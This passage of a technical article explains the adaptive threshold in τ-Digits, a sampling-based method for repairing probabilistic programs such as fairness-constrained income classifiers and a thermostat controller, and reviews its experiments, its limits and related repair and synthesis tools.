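Nobody knows k in advance, and the only completely safe threshold is τ = 1, which blocks nothing. Adaptive τ-Digits therefore starts at τ = 1. Whenever it finds a better correct program, it lowers τ to that program's error, because the best correct program can't be further from the reference program than the best one found so far. The user can add a margin b to this error, though Drews and colleagues used none in their experiments.

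If the search ends with a program whose error is η larger than k, the final threshold is b + η above k, and the bound on the added failure probability becomes e<sup>−2m(b+η)²</sup>. Without a margin (b = 0), the bound is e<sup>−2mη²</sup>, which is small only if the missed program is clearly better than the one found. For m = 100 and η = 0.05, this bound is 0.61. Reducing it to 0.05 takes about 600 samples, or about 15,000 if η is 0.01.

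The actual risk is again lower. If the search has found a program with an error of 0.15 and there is a better one with an error of 0.10, the threshold blocks the better program's labelling of 100 samples with a probability of 0.04. If the program found has an error of 0.11, the probability rises to 0.30, but its error is then only 0.01 higher than the better program's.

Drews and colleagues call their claims about the adaptive version "slightly weak". Strictly, the claims apply only to a search that uses the final threshold from the start. The adaptive search derives its threshold from the same samples it then evaluates.

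A short argument closes this gap for the version without a margin. Suppose the samples form an ε-net for the program sought, which is ε-robust, and choose an η of at least ε. If the final error exceeds k + η, so does the final threshold. The search must then have blocked the right labelling, since otherwise it would have found a correct program with an error of at most k + ε. That labelling therefore has more than (k + η)m disagreements, which happens with a probability of at most e<sup>−2mη²</sup>. So the adaptive search ends with an error of at most k + η with a probability of at least 1 − δ − e<sup>−2mη²</sup>.

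## What the experiments showed, and where the method stops

The convergence theorem requires more samples than most searches can reach, so it doesn't establish how good the result of a short search is. Both papers report experiments that test this with runs of a few minutes.

### Repairing income classifiers

Albarghouthi and colleagues trained classifiers on census data with 14 demographic features of more than 30,000 people. The classifiers predict whether a person has a high income, and they had to predict a high income for women at least 0.85 times as often as for men. The researchers kept training until they had three decision trees and three support vector machines that failed this requirement. Most failed because they relied heavily on capital gains, which correlate strongly with sex in this data.

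The population model came from the same data. It draws features from Gaussian distributions, and some of the features are correlated. The model and a classifier together took 20 to 100 lines of code. The paper reports at most three features per classifier, although the largest support vector machine has six constants, enough for five weights and a threshold.

Each decision tree had one sketch, and each support vector machine had several. The first sketch of a support vector machine had a hole for every constant. In each later sketch, the researchers fixed one more weight at its original value, starting with the weight of the feature that carries the least information about sex, until only the threshold could change. This gave 18 repair problems, and Digits had 600 seconds for each.

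Digits found a program that met the requirement in all 18 cases. Repair changed 3%, 10% and 14% of the trees' predictions. For the support vector machines, the table gives the error of the best program, with the number of samples in brackets.

| Holes | svm3 | svm4 | svm5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | – | – | 0.131 (8) |
| 5 | – | 0.197 (10) | 0.122 (10) |
| 4 | 0.067 (16) | 0.204 (13) | 0.103 (13) |
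| 3 | 0.062 (23) | 0.195 (22) | 0.096 (23) |
| 2 | 0.046 (91) | 0.040 (83) | 0.056 (88) |
| 1 | 0.060 (661) | 0.044 (628) | 0.067 (598) |

The results for svm4 show the trade-off between the sketch's freedom and the search's depth most clearly. The sketch with five holes contains every program in the sketch with two, including the one with an error of 0.040. Yet the search with five holes got through only 10 samples and returned a program that changes almost five times as many predictions. The search with one hole went deepest, but its result was slightly worse than with two because moving the threshold alone can't produce the best repairs. All three machines did best with two holes, so the choice of sketch mattered as much as the search.

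The results for 8 or 10 samples also depend on which samples the search draws. Albarghouthi and colleagues repaired one of the trees with 20 different random seeds. The errors varied widely at first, but less as the number of samples grew. When they repeated the runs without the preference for small changes to the constants, the search took longer to find good programs.

The paper doesn't report how accurate the repaired classifiers are. Accuracy under the population model can't fall by more than the error, but for svm4 with five holes that limit is almost 20 percentage points.

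### Testing the threshold

The best repairs in these runs are unknown, so the results can't show how close the repairs found are to the best ones. Drews and colleagues therefore constructed problems with known best solutions. The inputs are points drawn uniformly from a line segment, a square or a cube with sides from −1 to 1, and each program accepts the points inside a box. The reference program accepts points whose first coordinate lies between 0 and 2b, which make up a fraction b of all points. A correct program must accept at least a fraction b of all points, and at least as many with a negative first coordinate as with a positive one.

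The smallest possible error is b. Suppose a program accepts a share n of all points on the negative side and a share p on the positive side. All of n counts as error, because the reference program accepts nothing on the negative side. The reference program accepts a share b on the positive side, so the two programs differ on at least b − p there. The total error is therefore at least n + b − p, which is at least b because n can't be smaller than p. On the line with b = 0.1, the reference program accepts the interval from 0 to 0.2, and a program that accepts the interval from −0.2 to 0.2 has an error of exactly 0.1.

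Drews and colleagues set b to 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2 and ran each problem for two minutes with several fixed thresholds between 0.07 and 1, and once with the adaptive threshold. In the case they discuss in detail, the line with b = 0.1, every version came very close to the optimum, including the one that blocks nothing. Low thresholds took the search deeper, and the adaptive search did at least as well as the low fixed ones because it found reasonable programs early. The main benefit of the threshold on these problems was therefore a stronger guarantee rather than a better program. The advantage shrank drastically for larger b, because the threshold then has to be higher.

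The 18 repair problems were harder, but the programs improved on them too. Drews and colleagues gave the original Digits and the adaptive version ten minutes each on the same samples. The adaptive version searched deeper on every problem, by a factor of 2.4 on average, and found a better program on 10 of the 18. On the rest, either the original search was already close to the optimum or the formulas were so hard that both versions stayed shallow. For the shallowest searches, a factor of 2.4 isn't enough. It would take a search from 10 samples to 24, still far too few for the sample formula to guarantee anything.

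### The thermostat

The third test was a controller for a heater. Chaudhuri, Clochard and Solar-Lezama had used it in 2014 to test a different method, smoothed proof search. The room's starting temperature is random, drawn from one of three equally likely bell curves centered at 30, 35 and 50 degrees. The target temperature is around 75 degrees. Digits has to choose the heater's power and the temperatures at which it switches on and off. At each step, the temperature must stay below 120 degrees with a probability of more than 0.9.

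The original task was to minimise the expected distance between the final temperature and the target. Digits can't do this because its error is a probability. Drews and colleagues therefore had the program return 0 if the final temperature was within N degrees of the target and 1 otherwise, with N set to 2, 4 or 8. The reference program always returns 0, so the error is the probability of missing the target by N degrees or more, regardless of the size of the miss.

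The researchers wrote out the loop for 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps and ran each version for ten minutes. With 5 steps, the controllers did poorly because they had too little time to heat. The first step only switches the heater on, and the other four raise the temperature by at most 34 degrees at full power, while two thirds of the starting temperatures are typically 40 or 45 degrees below the target. Ten steps can add 61 degrees, and the results improved. Better controllers should exist with 20 and 40 steps, but the search found worse ones because the formulas became so hard to solve that it completed very few samples.

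The depth rises sharply for N = 8 and 10 steps, an apparent exception. The tolerance there is so loose that an early call happened to return a controller with an error below 0.001, and the adaptive search lowered its threshold to about that value. At this threshold, a labelling can't contain any disagreements until the search has drawn about 1,000 samples, so only one labelling per level stays open and the search skips most calls. The controller is a real success, but the depth doesn't show how well the search handles ten-step formulas.

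The thermostat test is also undemanding, because almost every way of filling the holes in the sketch meets its probabilistic safety requirement. The heater switches off by the time the room is 10 degrees above the target, and one step adds at most 10 degrees, so the temperature stays below about 95. The test does show how well τ-Digits reduces the error.

Smoothed proof search, an older method, has the opposite strengths to Digits. As Drews and colleagues describe it, the method turns correctness and the expected value into one smooth function and searches numerically for a local optimum. It can minimise an expected distance directly, but it has no convergence guarantee and can't handle requirements as rich as the fairness ratio. The two methods have not been tested on the same task, because the 2019 paper changed the thermostat problem and reports no run of smoothed proof search on the new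 version.

### Proof or sampling

The theory assumes a verifier that makes no mistakes, and the 2017 paper came closer to this than the 2019 paper. In the 2017 paper, the search used sampling to sort candidates quickly, and FairSquare then had to prove that the final program met the requirement. The 2019 verifier relied on sampling alone. It ran a candidate on random inputs and computed probabilities with 95% confidence using Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed frequency is likely to be from the true probability. Drews and colleagues call this "potentially unsound".

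Estimating one probability to within 0.01 at this confidence takes about 18,400 random inputs, which requires little compute for a small program. But a search may check more than a thousand candidates and then choose the one with the smallest error. A noisy check is most likely to pass incorrect programs that only just miss the requirement, and these can have smaller errors than the best correct program. In the adaptive version, such a mistake also lowers the threshold to the incorrect program's error, which may block the correct ones. A final proof would show that the chosen program is incorrect, but it wouldn't recover the labellings that the search had skipped.

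FairSquare probably could not have handled the thermostat program. In his dissertation, Drews tried the tool on two control programs whose loops run at most 5 and 10 times. Within two hours, FairSquare completed the first stage of its analysis only for versions cut to 4 and 7 steps.

### What limits the method

All of these programs are tiny, and Albarghouthi and colleagues concede that their problems are on "a much smaller scale than industrial applications of machine learning". Adding holes or lengthening loops makes the search shallower, and the threshold only delays this. Digits also handles only true-or-false outputs directly, so the thermostat's temperature had to become a yes-or-no question.

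A longer search can't correct errors in the population model. In the hiring example, the repair to ranks 1 to 14 fails the 80% rule if the mean rank of minority applicants is 16 instead of 15, because the ratio falls from 0.805 to 0.75. Digits makes this problem worse because it looks for the smallest repair, which normally just meets the requirement. Requiring a higher ratio than necessary would leave some room for error but change more decisions.

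Someone also has to choose the requirement. Drews points out that researchers disagree about how to define fairness and that some definitions contradict each other. The 2017 repairs use group fairness, which compares the rates at which groups receive a favourable outcome. Individual fairness requires similar people to get similar outcomes. A postcondition in Digits constrains the probability of outcomes in single runs of a program, so it cannot directly compare two people.

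Finally, Digits uses no information about why a program is unfair. Most of the income classifiers failed because of capital gains, but the search didn't have this information, so it couldn't start there. FairSquare's proof of unfairness is little help, because it is a long list of boxes that people can't easily interpret. Drews suggests turning such proofs into explanations and names debugging probabilistic programs as an open problem.

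His other proposals would widen the range of programs:

- For more than two possible outputs, each node of the trie would get one child per output. The Natarajan dimension, which extends the VC dimension to several classes, would take over in the convergence proof. Drews leaves open what this would do to the number of calls.
- For numerical outputs, the search could divide the number line into intervals, treat these as classes and refine them step by step.
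- Loop summarisation, which replaces a loop with a formula for its overall effect, could avoid writing out every step. Program slicing, which removes code irrelevant to the question, could simplify the formulas.
- A faster synthesizer could replace the SMT solver, even one that sometimes overlooks a fitting program. Since Digits abandons a branch as soon as a call fails, one oversight could cost it many programs, and Drews asks whether a weaker guarantee would survive.

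### Later work on repair and synthesis

*Fairness-guided SMT-based Rectification of Decision Trees and Random Forests* (Zhang, Beschastnikh and colleagues, 2020) offers the most direct comparison. Its tool, FairRepair, uses a data set of past decisions in place of the population model. It divides a decision tree into its paths, splits each path by sex or another sensitive attribute, and counts the people in each part. A linear optimisation then gives a lower limit on the share of decisions that must change. A solver searches for outcomes to flip so that the tree becomes fair and the total change stays within a chosen factor of this limit. If there is no solution, FairRepair splits the paths further and tries again.

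Probabilities over a finite data set are counts, so the fairness requirement can be written into the solver's formula. FairRepair therefore doesn't need to guess labellings or check candidates afterwards, and it handled trees with 10,000 leaves. On the census data, it changed 6.2% of decisions within five minutes at a fairness ratio of 0.9. Zhang and colleagues compare this with 9.8% for Digits in ten minutes at 0.85, but note that the results are not directly comparable. The 9.8% figure comes from one small tree, and the 2017 results range from 3% to 20.4%.

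FairRepair's advantages depend on two assumptions. The first is that the data set represents the population exactly, so FairRepair's guarantee can fail for new applicants, just as Digits' guarantee can fail if its population model is wrong. The second is that the repaired tree may use the sensitive attribute. A man and a woman with otherwise identical data may then get different decisions, which violates individual fairness even though group fairness allows it.

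*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) aims for individual fairness. Its tool, ProF, takes a list of people and, for each one, considers everyone who differs from that person only in attributes such as sex or age. It computes bounds on the network's internal values over this set and adjusts the network to tighten them. It then solves an optimisation problem to find a change to the last layer that gives everyone in the set the same decision. The proof covers only the sets around the listed people, but unfairness also fell by an average of 96% on the full data sets. Digits, which the paper does not cite, gives a guarantee about the population as a whole but none about any individual. For group fairness in neural networks, Ma and colleagues point to NeuFair, which has statistical guarantees, and AutoRIC, which uses constraint solving.

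*Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) addresses the missing explanations with Remi, a tool that learns simple rules describing where a program treats people differently because of a protected attribute. One example is a hiring program from the work on FairSquare. Among 30,000 simulated applicants, Remi found 2,250 who would have received a different decision with a different ethnicity, and it learned 97 rules that cover 98% of these cases. One rule describes applicants with about 12 to 15 years of experience from colleges ranked roughly 15 to 17, for whom a change of ethnicity worsens the college rank enough to reverse the decision. Using the rules to intercept such decisions reduced the 2,250 cases to 2. Unlike Digits, Remi locates the unfairness, but it relies on simulated applicants and provides no proof.

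Outside fairness, *Inductive Synthesis for Probabilistic Programs Reaches New Horizons* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2021) also starts from a sketch and a requirement about probabilities. Its sketch stands for a finite family of Markov chains, systems that move between finitely many states with fixed probabilities. When a candidate fails, the counterexample is a part of the program that is enough to violate the requirement, rather than a single input. The search can then discard every other candidate that shares this part. On hard problems, such as controllers that observe only part of their surroundings, the method cut the running time from a day to minutes. Digits searches infinitely many programs with real-valued constants, and a candidate that fails the probabilistic requirement rules out no others. It narrows its search only when it finds a labelling that no program can produce.
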